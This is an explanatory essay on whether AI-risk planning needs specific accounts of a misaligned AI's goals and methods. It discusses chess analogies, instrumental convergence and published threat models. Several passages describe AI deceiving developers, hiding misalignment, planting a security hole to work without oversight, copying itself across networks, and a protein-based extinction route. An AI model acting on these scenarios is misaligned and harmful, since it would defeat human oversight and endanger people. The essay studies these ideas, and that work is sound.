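# Unpredictable goals of misaligned AI, and whether the details of AI harm matter for planning

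## What is in dispute and the terms it uses

Some research on AI risk concerns the possibility that an advanced AI system will act against its developers' wishes and do harm on a very large scale. People who take that possibility seriously disagree about how much anyone needs to know in advance about such a system's goals and methods. Some hold that nobody can know these details and that knowing them would change little, since the general danger is clear enough to act on. Others reply that designing, testing or ranking safety measures requires a specific account of what goes wrong.

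The dispute usually starts when someone who hears that AI could kill everyone asks how, and is told that the "how" does not matter. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked the question in nearly those words, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had written that no other human activity was as dangerous, and began its answer with two broad paths that worry experts. Many advocates prefer not to name paths, and say instead that a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will do it. *meta alignment communication wack a mole*, a post about explaining AI risk to the public, gives a reason for this habit that has more to do with audiences than with logic. A speaker who offers an example or two has to add that the list is incomplete, and that a superintelligence (an AI far better than any human at nearly every mental task) would see options that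 people have missed. A caveat that long loses the audience and rarely survives the cut to a short video clip, while an analogy is short enough to be kept.

So people sometimes refuse to go into detail only because of how they want to present their case, and the person who asked may fairly wonder whether they have a detailed answer. Part of the trouble is that "how" combines several questions.

### Motive, method and result

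Any account of AI harm contains three kinds of detail: the motive (the system's goal), the method (how it acts) and the result (the damage that follows). A person can be confident about one of these and ignorant of another.

Suppose that an electricity company uses an AI system to schedule repairs and keep the log of faults. An engineer finds that the system has been deleting entries, so she knows the method but not the motive. Training may have rewarded the system for short fault lists, it may be trying to avoid replacement, or a manager may have told it to keep the log tidy. She can still be confident of the result. Crews do not repair faults they never hear about, so part of the network will eventually fail.

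In another version of the case, the engineer has seen no deletions, but the developers have told her that the system aims at a short fault list. She knows the motive but not the method, since the system might delete entries or talk technicians out of filing them. She can still predict that the log will come to show fewer faults than the network has.

Her confidence about the result comes from a method in one version and a motive in the other. If she had neither, she would need some other reason to be confident. Anyone who says that a future AI's motive and method are unknowable but that the result is still clear is in roughly the same position.

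Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known defenders of that position, separates three questions in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. They are why AIs would want strange things (motive), why strange wants would lead them to kill people, and how they would do it (method). Soares thinks he can answer the second without settling the other two. In his view, an AI that did not care about people would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect.

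*But why would the AI kill us?* defends the same step at more length, for an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity. Such an AI would have no reason to hate anyone, but living things contain energy and matter that it could put to other uses. The argument doesn't specify the AI's final goal, but it does assume that the AI wants a lot of energy and matter, so it doesn't apply to an indifferent AI that wants very little.

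Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that if AI systems attacked human civilisation they could win, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. It argues that a reader who accepts this should already worry, before any analysis of how or why an AI might form its own goals. This conditional claim about capability concerns how bad an attack would be. On the chance of an attack, the post shifts the burden of proof to anyone building a thing that could end civilisation if it "tried", who should have to explain why it would not.

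### How training shapes an AI's goals

The claim that nobody can predict a misaligned AI's motive is based largely on how developers make AI systems. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a huge set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a piece of text into a guess at what comes next. Developers start with roughly random numbers and let a program adjust them.

In the first stage, that program feeds the model text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A formula called a loss function turns the model's error into a single number, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 25% gives a loss of about 1.4. The program works out which small change to each parameter would lower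 the loss, makes all the changes together, and moves on to the next batch of text. This procedure is called gradient descent. Manning's *How does GPT Learn?*, a textbook chapter, explains that a loss must be specific, computable and smooth, so developers use a stand-in when the quantity they care about, such as accuracy, is not smooth. The loss is therefore already a substitute for another quantity before anyone has tried to make the model behave well.

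Developers train a text-predicting model in further stages to make it a helpful assistant. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Greenberg says that people write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They also compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict those preferences so that it can score many more answers. Training then adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, which is what "reinforcement" means here. Soares adds that newer models go through another stage, in which they write out long stretches of working on mathematical and other problems, and training reinforces the working that led to a correct solution.

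No one in this process writes down a goal that the finished system must obey. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (the 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky), explains that engineers write readable code to tune the numbers, but the AI is the tuned numbers. An engineer can look for the faulty line when an ordinary program goes wrong, but a language model has no such line. Developers can put written instructions before each conversation, but Soares says this had little effect when OpenAI tried it on a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much.

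Developers influence a model's goals, even though they don't write them in. They choose the texts, examples, raters and problems used in training, and all of these affect the result. The worry comes from what these choices leave undetermined. Soares gives the example of a model that gets a thumbs-up both when it helps a user and when it flatters one. If none of the raters is at risk of psychosis, the ratings may never separate the two. A model that has learned to help and a model that has learned to flatter can then score alike in training, and the difference appears only with a user whom flattery harms.

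This is a problem of generalisation, or how a trained system behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. Flattery in the example is a proxy goal, meaning one that went along with reward in training but is not what the developers wanted. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on the mathematics of alignment, argues that because systems can generalise differently, standard testing cannot by itself give assurance that a widely deployed general system is safe. It proposes a statistical theory that would connect patterns in the training data to structure inside the model, and that structure to behaviour in new situations. Someone could accept this argument and still deny that an AI's goals are unpredictable in principle, since they may be unpredictable only until such a theory exists.

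### What "misaligned" means

A misaligned AI is one that pursues something its developers did not intend and would not endorse. A goal is an outcome, or a property of actions, towards which a system's behaviour is systematically directed. Neither definition refers to feelings. A Lawfare article on Yudkowsky and Soares's book reports that they use "wanting" in a similar way. They describe the chess program Stockfish as wanting to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and takes advantage of openings. They also think that training a system to succeed at hard tasks trains it to want in this sense.

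The definition covers two different failures. In the first, the AI pursues its target as stated, but the target was stated badly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In the second, training fails to give the AI the intended target. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, a conversation published by the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Soares imagines an AI that is supposed to run a paperclip business but starts producing something nobody mentioned. He regards this as the harder problem, or at least the earlier one. When Mounk asks him what a mature AI would want, he answers that it is "very hard to predict".

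The two men also disagree about why, in real cases, chatbots have told users in a psychotic state that they are "the chosen one". Mounk sees no need for a strange drive to explain this. He says developers trained the model both to please its users and to respect certain rules, and the two aims conflicted. Soares replies that the same models, when asked, will say that such answers are unhelpful, yet they give them anyway. To him, this looks more like the pursuit of a stand-in for helpfulness. The behaviour as they describe it fits both explanations. On either one, the system is misaligned because its developers would not endorse its priorities, and Soares himself insists that no malice is involved.

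In the electricity case, by contrast, one possible explanation involves no misalignment. If a manager told the system to tidy the log and it did so as he intended, the manager is at fault.

### Threat models and measures

A threat model is a specific account of how harm comes about, including which system causes it, the system's motive and method, and the result. For example, an AI that schedules repairs aims for a short fault list, so it deletes entries, and a substation fails. A scenario is a threat model told as a sequence of events, like the story of human extinction that takes up the second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

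A general measure works much the same whatever the details of the threat, while a specific measure works only against certain motives or methods. The engineer takes a general measure if she switches the scheduler off and goes back to paper. She takes a specific one if she has the developers retrain it so that short fault lists no longer earn reward, which would not help if the system was trying to avoid replacement. Many measures are general in some respects and specific in others. A second copy of the log that the system cannot alter protects against deletion whatever the motive, but not against the system talking technicians out of filing reports, so it is general as to motive and specific as to method. Anyone who calls a measure "general" should therefore say which details it is general over.

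### The two positions and the questions that divide them

Those who think the details hardly matter argue from the outcome. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents the book as making one "easy call", that by default, people who build superhuman AI lose control of it. Loss of control here means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, a supplement on the book's website, that their extinction scenario is not a prediction, and that the outcome is often more predictable than the pathway because many pathways lead to the same outcome. They favour correspondingly general measures. For instance, Soares tells lawmakers to preserve the option of shutting AI down.

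Those who ask for specific accounts of harm argue that even a developer who is already worried has to decide what to test for and which safeguard to fund first. A warning that "it will go badly somehow" does not help with either decision. Specific accounts may also show how close the danger is. An article in Noema describes checkpoints that lie along any path from a rogue AI to human extinction, and treats them as red flags that would show when the risk had become more pressing.

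The two sides disagree on three questions. Can anyone predict an AI's goals from its training or its behaviour so far? Do different goals lead to the same danger? And do the measures that would reduce the danger depend on its details?

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard argument that different goals lead to the same danger, then criticises it. According to this argument, if most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because such systems will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually gain power and resources until they control the future. The argument does not depend on which of these happens. It relies heavily on grouping many different goals together as "bad" and assuming that they all lead to much the same outcome.

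Whether anyone can predict a misaligned AI's goals and whether those goals matter for planning are separate questions, although people often treat them as one. The goals could matter even if nobody can predict them. To conclude that they don't matter, one must also assume that the measures worth taking work regardless of the goal. That assumption is enough by itself, because the same measures would then be right even if everyone knew the AI's goals.

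A person may therefore consistently hold that goals are unpredictable and that details matter. The engineer who cannot tell why the scheduler deletes entries is in this position if she has to choose between retraining the system and talking to the manager. Not knowing the cause makes the choice hard and gives her a good reason to investigate. A person may also consistently hold that goals are predictable and that details do not matter. The engineer's colleague may be quite sure that the system is trying to keep the fault list short, but think this irrelevant because he plans to switch the system off anyway.

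## The case that the outcome can be predicted when the details cannot

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge planned but never wrote a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. An author cannot give a character a cleverer plan than the author can think of. Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails when people imagine minds greater than their own.

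People who think the outcome of misaligned AI is predictable agree with Vinge that nobody can foresee a more intelligent agent's moves, but they think people can often foresee the result of those moves.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not always have predicted its moves. They did know that it would try to win, and the more they trusted its strength, the more confident they could be about the result and the less confident about its next move. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty.

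A reader of the Arbital page objected, correctly, that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through all its calculations on paper. But the principle concerns prediction without a machine's help, and that person would in effect be running Deep Blue very slowly. The objection does show that the only obstacle is a shortage of computation. Developers can find out how an AI system acts in a situation by putting a copy of it there and watching, except in situations that they cannot stage or have not thought of.

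### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what a person believes when he believes that Kasparov is a great chess player but cannot guess his moves. He imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for both, the one that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the final position, where he puts more probability on positions in which Kasparov has won. The forecast is vague because there are a vast number of such positions, but a draw or a loss would still prove it wrong.

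His everyday example is a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He cannot say whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. An astronomer predicting a planet's position has to work forward from where it is now, but his own prediction doesn't depend on where the drive begins. He does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

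### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment about Deep Blue illustrates the same idea. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and that its human opponent, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% probability. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its move at random with those same probabilities. The opponent's predictions about the next move are the same for both players, but he should expect to lose to Deep Blue and easily beat RandomBlue.

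The odds are the same because they measure the opponent's ignorance, which is equal in both cases. Suppose, for simplicity, that only one of the 20 moves keeps a winning position, that the opponent cannot tell which, and that Deep Blue finds it 99% of the time. To the opponent, each move still has a 5% chance of being Deep Blue's choice. That is the sum of a 4.95% chance that it is the good move and Deep Blue finds it, and a 0.05% chance that it is a bad move and Deep Blue plays it by mistake. RandomBlue also plays each move with a probability of 5%, so it finds the good one only 5% of the time. Over ten such positions, Deep Blue keeps its win about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power), while RandomBlue does so about once in ten trillion games (0.05 to the tenth power).

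The opponent should also react differently to a strange-looking move. If Deep Blue plays it, he should suspect that the move is better than he thought, because the program rated it above the alternatives. If RandomBlue plays it, it is probably a blunder.

With unlimited time, he could search the game to its end, find the good move and be nearly certain that Deep Blue would play it. He lacks that time, so he cannot predict the winner by combining his odds for each move. His confidence that Deep Blue will win comes from what he knows about how it chooses its moves.

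### What the forecast depends on

RandomBlue, which picks its chess moves at random, is as hard to predict as Deep Blue but loses anyway, so unpredictability alone is not evidence of strength. Yudkowsky (2015) acknowledges in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a program that searches options people rarely consider may surprise them while being less competent than they are, and he thinks most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour can be read this way. A forecast that the agent will win needs separate evidence that it is more capable than its opponents.

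Predicting the winner from skill also requires a starting position from which greater skill is enough to win. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, reports an estimated 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating the chess engine Stockfish in an even game. But titotal could obviously win if Stockfish had only a king, and so asks how many pieces the engine must give up before its skill no longer makes up for them. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* also draws from chess the lesson that "superintelligence is not omnipotence", even though its author would bet his life savings on the chess program AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together.

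An AI that begins with no money, factories or legal standing, against eight billion people who have all three, is surely at a disadvantage, like a chess player missing some pieces. Nobody can tell from chess how much that matters. Soares told Mounk that humans started on the savannah with only their bare hands and went on to build nuclear weapons, and that an AI with money can pay people to act for it. Mounk replied that no creator was supervising early humans, ready to step in. This seems to me a real difference, and Soares partly accepts it, since he says people could still shut AI development down. He sets a higher bar for when he would expect them to lose, describing an AI that beats the smartest human at every mental task, thinks a thousand times faster, and runs on computers that nobody knows it is using.

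The outcome also depends on the domain. Even a perfect player can only draw at noughts and crosses against someone who knows the basic strategy, because people can play that game perfectly too. A chess novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but he can be sure that it won't knock the board over. Yudkowsky warns against taking much comfort from such limits, because every game and every computer is part of a far more complicated world. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program that got onto the internet could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

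In a rich enough domain, people may not recognise a winning move even when they see it. Yudkowsky gives the example of people in the 11th century, who would have understood cooling a house with river water but would have made no sense of a sketch of an air conditioner, because they did not know the physics that makes it work.

A domain can also be too unpredictable for skill alone to decide the outcome. One reader of Understanding AI argued that wars and economies are chaotic, so no AI could predict how its actions in them would turn out. Another thought an AI would only need to predict much better than people do. The second reader is right that perfect prediction is unnecessary, but luck still reduces the better player's advantage. A strong backgammon player loses to a weaker one far more often than a strong chess player does, because backgammon has dice. A forecast about who will win in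 the real world should therefore be less confident than a forecast that Kasparov will win at chess, unless the gap in ability is much wider or the AI can try again after a failure.

### When nobody knows the goal

The argument's most awkward requirement is that the forecaster must know what the agent wants. *Belief in Intelligence* says explicitly that Yudkowsky can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov's goal. If a brilliant stranger played instead, he might want to win, to make the game last all night, or to finish with his pawns in a pretty pattern. Someone who knows only that the stranger is brilliant can predict that he will probably get what he wants, but not how the game will end.

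One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* did not find the airport case strange and compared it with a thermostat. If he sets the dial to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows how much less can be predicted when the goal is unknown. A visitor who cannot see the dial can predict that the room will settle at some steady temperature, but not whether it will be warm enough to go without a coat.

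By Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, people are in the visitor's position with a misaligned AI. Soares thinks predicting what it will want is about as hard as predicting ice cream would have been for someone who studied early humans. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the most likely outcome as an AI using up the Earth for resources "in pursuit of some end", without specifying the end. The chess analogy on its own therefore cannot support the forecast of extinction.

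Their argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. When Greenberg asked on Clearer Thinking how important this was to the argument, Soares called it central, reasoning that a bit more energy or thinking time helps with almost any set of goals.

In an essay on the website of MIRI, the institute that Soares heads, Yudkowsky pairs instrumental convergence with what he calls orthogonality, the claim that high intelligence can in principle serve almost any goal. If so, greater intelligence will not by itself make an AI kind. Besides seeking resources, he argues, an AI whose goal was to make paperclips would also try to improve itself, persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and hide any sign of misalignment until it was almost certain of winning.

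A variation on the airport example shows how this is supposed to work. A passenger who has no idea where his friend is going can still predict that she will stop for fuel if the journey is long. Similarly, someone who found a huge alien machine might recognise pipes and power cables without knowing what the machine was for. The forecaster knows one step towards the final goal without knowing the goal itself, and he applies the Kasparov reasoning to that step. A very capable agent that wants resources will probably get them.

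This helps, but the forecaster still has to know something about the goal. The passenger's prediction fails if the friend is only going round the corner. Soares told Mounk that he does not claim every AI would kill people, and that a really lazy one might not. He sets the lazy AI aside on the grounds that it would not sell, and that a company that made one would train another that did more. That may well be right, but it is a claim about what developers select for. It is also a separate question whether the goals that training produces, even ambitious ones, would lead an AI to take so many resources that there is no room for people.

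### The arithmetic of added detail

The extinction story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows an AI called Sable. They say in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they chose the story because it was plausible and easy to write, and that they started it close to the present so they would have to invent less. They expect the real future to be stranger, and they compare the difficulty of describing it to that of explaining social media and obesity to someone in 1925, when most people had never listened to a radio or seen a refrigerator.

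They also warn that every detail gives a story another chance to be wrong, because two things can never be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. If a story has six details, each 70% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of about 12%. With four more such details, the probability falls to about 3%, although many readers will find the longer version more convincing.

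Showing that one such story is unlikely therefore doesn't show that its ending is unlikely. The same page describes other ways things could begin. There might be a breakthrough in long-term memory, or progress might stall for some years before a new kind of algorithm appears. Or AI might spread slowly through the economy, without any breakthrough, until the systems could push people aside if they tried. The page predicts the same ending for all of these.

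Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 5%. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. If a critic proves that one route is impossible, the overall risk falls by only about three percentage points, to about 37%.

These figures are invented, and the 40% is not an estimate. The calculation shows only how the total depends on its parts. Axios reports estimates of the real risk ranging from 10–25%, by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, to 99.99%, by AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, gives 10–20% but says that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

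The calculation also depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose that all ten routes require an AI to escape its developers' control, that the probability of escape is 10%, and that each route has a 50% chance of succeeding after an escape. Each route still has a 5% probability, but the total is now about 10%, because no route can succeed unless the AI escapes. Ruling out one route barely changes that total, while preventing the escape reduces it to zero.

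The routes Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind share steps. They say that optimistic stories tend to assume an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless, and that the general arguments in the first part of their book "ultimately carry the case". Every route, then, requires an AI that is misaligned and powerful enough to win. Soares told Mounk that his argument was "sort of disjunctive", with many reasons why people will fail, each sufficient by itself. He mentioned the habit of ignoring warning signs and the tendency to be overconfident with a new technology. He then turned to why an AI would be able to kill everyone, but the other reasons lead to extinction only if an AI has that ability, so it is not an alternative to them. He also said that his argument depends heavily on people's inability to keep sufficiently smart AIs under control.

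The conclusion could still be right. Someone who is 90% sure that the AI will be misaligned and, given that, 90% sure that it will be powerful enough should be about 81% sure of both, and then needs only one good route to the predicted outcome. But nearly all of that confidence comes from the two general claims, and the number of possible stories adds little. A critic therefore does better to challenge those claims than the details of the Sable story.

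Another commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* asked whether gravity was a genius, since a pinball takes an unpredictable path and still ends up in the hole at the bottom. Others replied that people can predict this because they know the table slopes, and that the prediction fails if something blocks the hole or the ball gets stuck. Extinction as a side effect is more like the pinball than like Kasparov's win, because the AI isn't aiming at it. The forecaster therefore has to give reasons to think that an AI's efforts would tend towards human death from many different starting points, just as the slope gives a reason to expect the ball to reach the hole.

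### If nobody can name a likely route

A sceptic may grant all this and still ask for one route that looks likely. If people have searched for years and the ten most likely routes they have found have a probability of 0.5% each, those ten add up to about 5%. Anyone who still gives the outcome a 40% probability must be assigning most of it to routes that nobody has described.

The more likely a search was to succeed, the more its failure should lower the total. Suppose someone starts out 40% confident that a workable route exists. If he thinks people would find such a route nine times out of ten, their failure should lower his confidence to about 6%. If he thinks they would find it only one time in five, he should still be at about 35%. Those who compare us with people in the 11th century looking at an air conditioner expect the search to fail either way, so its failure barely changes their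 estimate. That is consistent, but it means they also can't treat the absence of a known route as evidence for their view, and they need some other ground for their initial confidence. The chess novice has one because he can look up Deep Blue's past games, but no superhuman AI has a record of that kind.

The MIRI essay describes a concrete route, though not as a forecast. An AI orders custom-made proteins over the internet and pays or persuades someone to combine them, which starts a chain leading to microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, because a more intelligent system could use any method a human can think of and would probably find a better one. The reasoning is sound as long as the route would work. He recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he heard this less after the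 AI program AlphaFold 2. That answers one objection, but the other steps in the chain still need to be defended.

Some critics suspect that the vagueness is deliberate. The personal site fromjason.xyz calls the brevity of the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence declaration that hundreds of scientists have endorsed, "a clever trick". Anyone would agree that preventing extinction should be a priority, and the statement doesn't explain how AI would cause it. This criticism is fair to the statement but less fair to Yudkowsky and Soares. They make a claim that could turn out to be false, although the only conclusive test would be to build the AI they describe.

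Greenberg put to Soares a milder version of the complaint, from a listener who had said that climate scientists collect data and build models while people who worry about AI make "hand-wavy" theoretical arguments. Soares replied that real problems are not always fair. He imagined a country that tests a would-be dictator by letting him run a small village for a week while others watch. A benevolent man would behave well in the village, but so would a patient tyrant, so the test hardly helps the country decide whether to give him the army. Soares accepted that he had no meaningful statistics. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, but the example gives no reason to think that most candidates are tyrants. He bases that part of his case on theory and on signs of unwanted drives in current systems.

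### Keeping the details private

Others stay vague because a detailed account might do harm. A careful description of how an AI could make a weapon might help a person make one. It might also end up in the training data for later models, and they could learn from it how a misaligned AI is supposed to behave or which safeguards it would have to get around.

The worry about weapons is serious for some methods, especially in biology and computer hacking, but it hardly applies to motives. Nobody becomes more dangerous by reading that an AI might hide its abilities to avoid retraining. The worry about training data does apply to motives, but novels and essays about treacherous machines are already plentiful, so one more general account probably adds little. However, it makes sense to keep the exact workings of a particular company's monitoring system off the internet.

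Both worries justify limiting who reads an account, but not doing without one. A bank doesn't publish the weak points of its vault, but its security staff need to know them. Secrecy also weakens the case of an advocate who asks for it. Outsiders can't tell whether the advocate has worked out a detailed account, so they have no reason to be more confident of the outcome.

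## The case that safety work needs specific accounts of harm

People who ask for specific accounts of harm think that a general warning gives too little help to anyone trying to prevent harm. They argue that researchers need a definite problem to work on, that critics need a claim they can check, and that planners have to write out different disasters to find the steps they share. They also argue that the phrase "hostile AI" already assumes more than it seems to.

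### A problem to work on

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, distinguishes two ways of choosing what to research. Some researchers start from a threat model. They extrapolate from current AI to a specific story of catastrophe, identify which features of AI systems make that story more likely, and try to fix those features now. Others do what Nanda calls "robustly good" work, which would help in almost any story. One example is interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is computing by examining its internal numbers.

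Nanda likes the first approach because research on a technology that doesn't exist yet easily loses focus, and even a flawed story gives it direction. He tries to reduce each story to a short list of assumptions. He also thinks most real projects fall between the two approaches.

Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, came to a similar view by talking to executives and other laboratories. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes very intelligent people talking past each other. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns that laboratories are gambling with humanity's future, while the computer scientist Andrew Ng dismisses such fears as science fiction. Dragan found it easier to help people reach a shared understanding by setting out the technical paths to harm. She sorts threats into misuse, accidents, systemic risks and "optimized misalignment",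 in which an AI competently pursues the wrong goal.

Her example of the last is a model that writes changes to a company's software. The engineers who rate its work miss subtle faults, so training rewards it for getting changes accepted, whether or not they do what the engineers want. Later the engineers trust the model enough to let it run experiments without checking every change. The best way to get many changes accepted is then to slip in one that creates a security hole and use it to install the rest without oversight.

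Sceptics can dispute any step in this story, and researchers can work on it. One project might help reviewers catch subtle faults, while another might test whether a model can pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike its training. Dragan thinks the danger largely depends on whether it can. She is less worried about models that plan by writing out their reasoning than about models that plan inside the network, because people can often monitor written reasoning.

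Her own threat model has changed. About a decade ago she worried that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a house of cards because it hadn't learned that anyone cared about it. Google's Gemini model has now learned this. She now worries that a model will learn what people want while its training leads it to pursue something else.

Dragan thinks the obvious remedy, asking the model what people want and training it to do that, is promising but not yet reliable. In one test, the question was whether to make people merely believe they were happy if making them really happy was too costly. The model answered no when prompted for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when prompted for only a yes or no.

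The old worry and the new one call for different research. The old worry was a robot that doesn't know it is doing wrong. It has no reason to hide what it does, so people will get chances to correct it. The new worry is a model that knows people would object, and so has a reason to hide what it does. A laboratory that assumed only that "AI will do something we don't want" would have seen no need to change its plans when language models acquired common sense.

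A threat model can also have too little or too much detail to guide research. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey by Google DeepMind researchers, assesses published threat models by whether they help people choose alignment projects. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI divides the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, gives each a probability, and arrives at an overall risk of about 5%. The reviewers find this division useful for locating disagreements, but they say it is hard to derive concrete research questions from the report because it does not explain how developers would end up with power-seeking systems.

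The reviewers have the opposite complaint about Ajeya Cotra's account. It follows a single model called Alex, which a company trains with human feedback on many tasks and then runs as a huge number of copies. The reviewers praise its detail on how such a model might learn to deceive, but they suspect that specifying the training method is unnecessary, since any method that produced a competent, creative planner would create much the same threat.

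These criticisms are mostly about how a system becomes dangerous and very little about how people would die, which narrows the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict how an AI would kill people, but they write a good deal about how training could give it strange goals, which is the part researchers can use.

Defenders of the general view can reply that a general argument assumes less and so is more likely to be true. A researcher who bets on the wrong mechanism may lose years of work. Someone who spent years teaching robots about houses of cards would have lost them, while interpretability research would have stayed useful. This is a good reason to fund some work that doesn't depend on one mechanism, but even a researcher who could read a network's internals would have to decide what to look for, since a wish for high scores would presumably look different from a plan to escape.

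A general argument also cannot justify every project proposed in response to it. Suppose a donor is convinced that AI will make wars more destructive, and a charity then asks her to fund better ways of training chatbots. That research may be valuable, but the charity still needs to explain why.

### A claim to check

Dubber and Lazar (2025) say in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms". In their view, the researchers reason from general principles and show only that a catastrophe is conceivable, without explaining how a misaligned system would cause large-scale damage. Dubber and Lazar fear that this encourages delay, because a reader who doesn't expect a sudden leap in AI capabilities could conclude that there is time to wait for clearer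 signs.

Dubber and Lazar describe military AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help. They expect states to build such agents because threatening an enemy's electricity and water is a strong deterrent, and to deploy them before testing them properly. An agent that escaped control could copy itself across many networks, so seizing one machine would not stop it. This scenario does not require superintelligence. Dubber and Lazar argue that existing AI tools can handle the first six stages of a standard seven-stage model of a cyberattack with little or no help. The exception is the last stage, in which the attacker acts on its objective.

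Critics can check this account by testing whether AI tools still fail at the last stage, or whether a large model can run on scattered computers with slow connections, which Dubber and Lazar admit is difficult. No comparable experiment tests the claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win.

However, the recommendations are less distinctive than the scenario. Dubber and Lazar want states to keep these tools away from proxies and criminals, and want operators to divide up their networks and keep manual controls and offline backups. They acknowledge that much of this has long been standard advice, and anyone worried about cyberattacks in general would recommend many of the same measures. The scenario adds urgency and a few more specific measures, such as tools for detecting a model that copies itself slowly and in stages.

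The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find the word "superintelligence" vague in a different way. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that "slippery concepts" have clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, replaces intelligence with capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. A system that could run a power station better than any engineer has the capability, but it has no power over the station until it gets access to the controls.

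In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long series of steps between a new capability and its effects on society. Someone has to build a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. People can intervene at each step. They argue that many of the limits on an AI's power are outside the system, so the AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

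They also make predictions that could turn out to be wrong, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction failed, they would have to explain why, and their readers would have learned something about the theory.

Yet Narayanan and Kapoor do not ask for detailed scenarios. The people behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 story in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent, have pressed them to say what 2035 or 2045 will look like. Narayanan and Kapoor decline because they think such forecasting makes sense only within the other side's worldview. They say even the social effects that current AI systems will have in three to five years are "anyone's guess".

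They therefore favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) applies this approach to biological attacks. An attacker who gets information from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies can screen orders for synthetic biology products and governments can track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an AI was involved. A planner doesn't need a theory of AI motives to choose these measures, but does need to know in some detail how such an attack works.

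The journalist Derek Thompson draws almost the opposite conclusion from similar uncertainty. As Kapoor and Narayanan report his view, AI's risks are unknown even to its developers, and this justifies extraordinary government restrictions on what companies may sell. They answer that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time. Uncertainty about the harm is not enough to choose between these policies. The choice also depends on facts such as how quickly dangerous capabilities spread and whether defenders can use the extra months.

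The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply that sides with *AI 2027*. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI systems would be enough without aligning them. It also rejects classing some dangers as "speculative risk" and giving them low priority.

The last point is serious, because there may be no good test for a real danger until it is close. Soares's patient tyrant, for example, behaves well until he has the army. In their remark about waiting, Dubber and Lazar also make an exception for an abrupt leap, which some of the people they criticise expect. And an AI might gain power by paying people, as Soares told Mounk.

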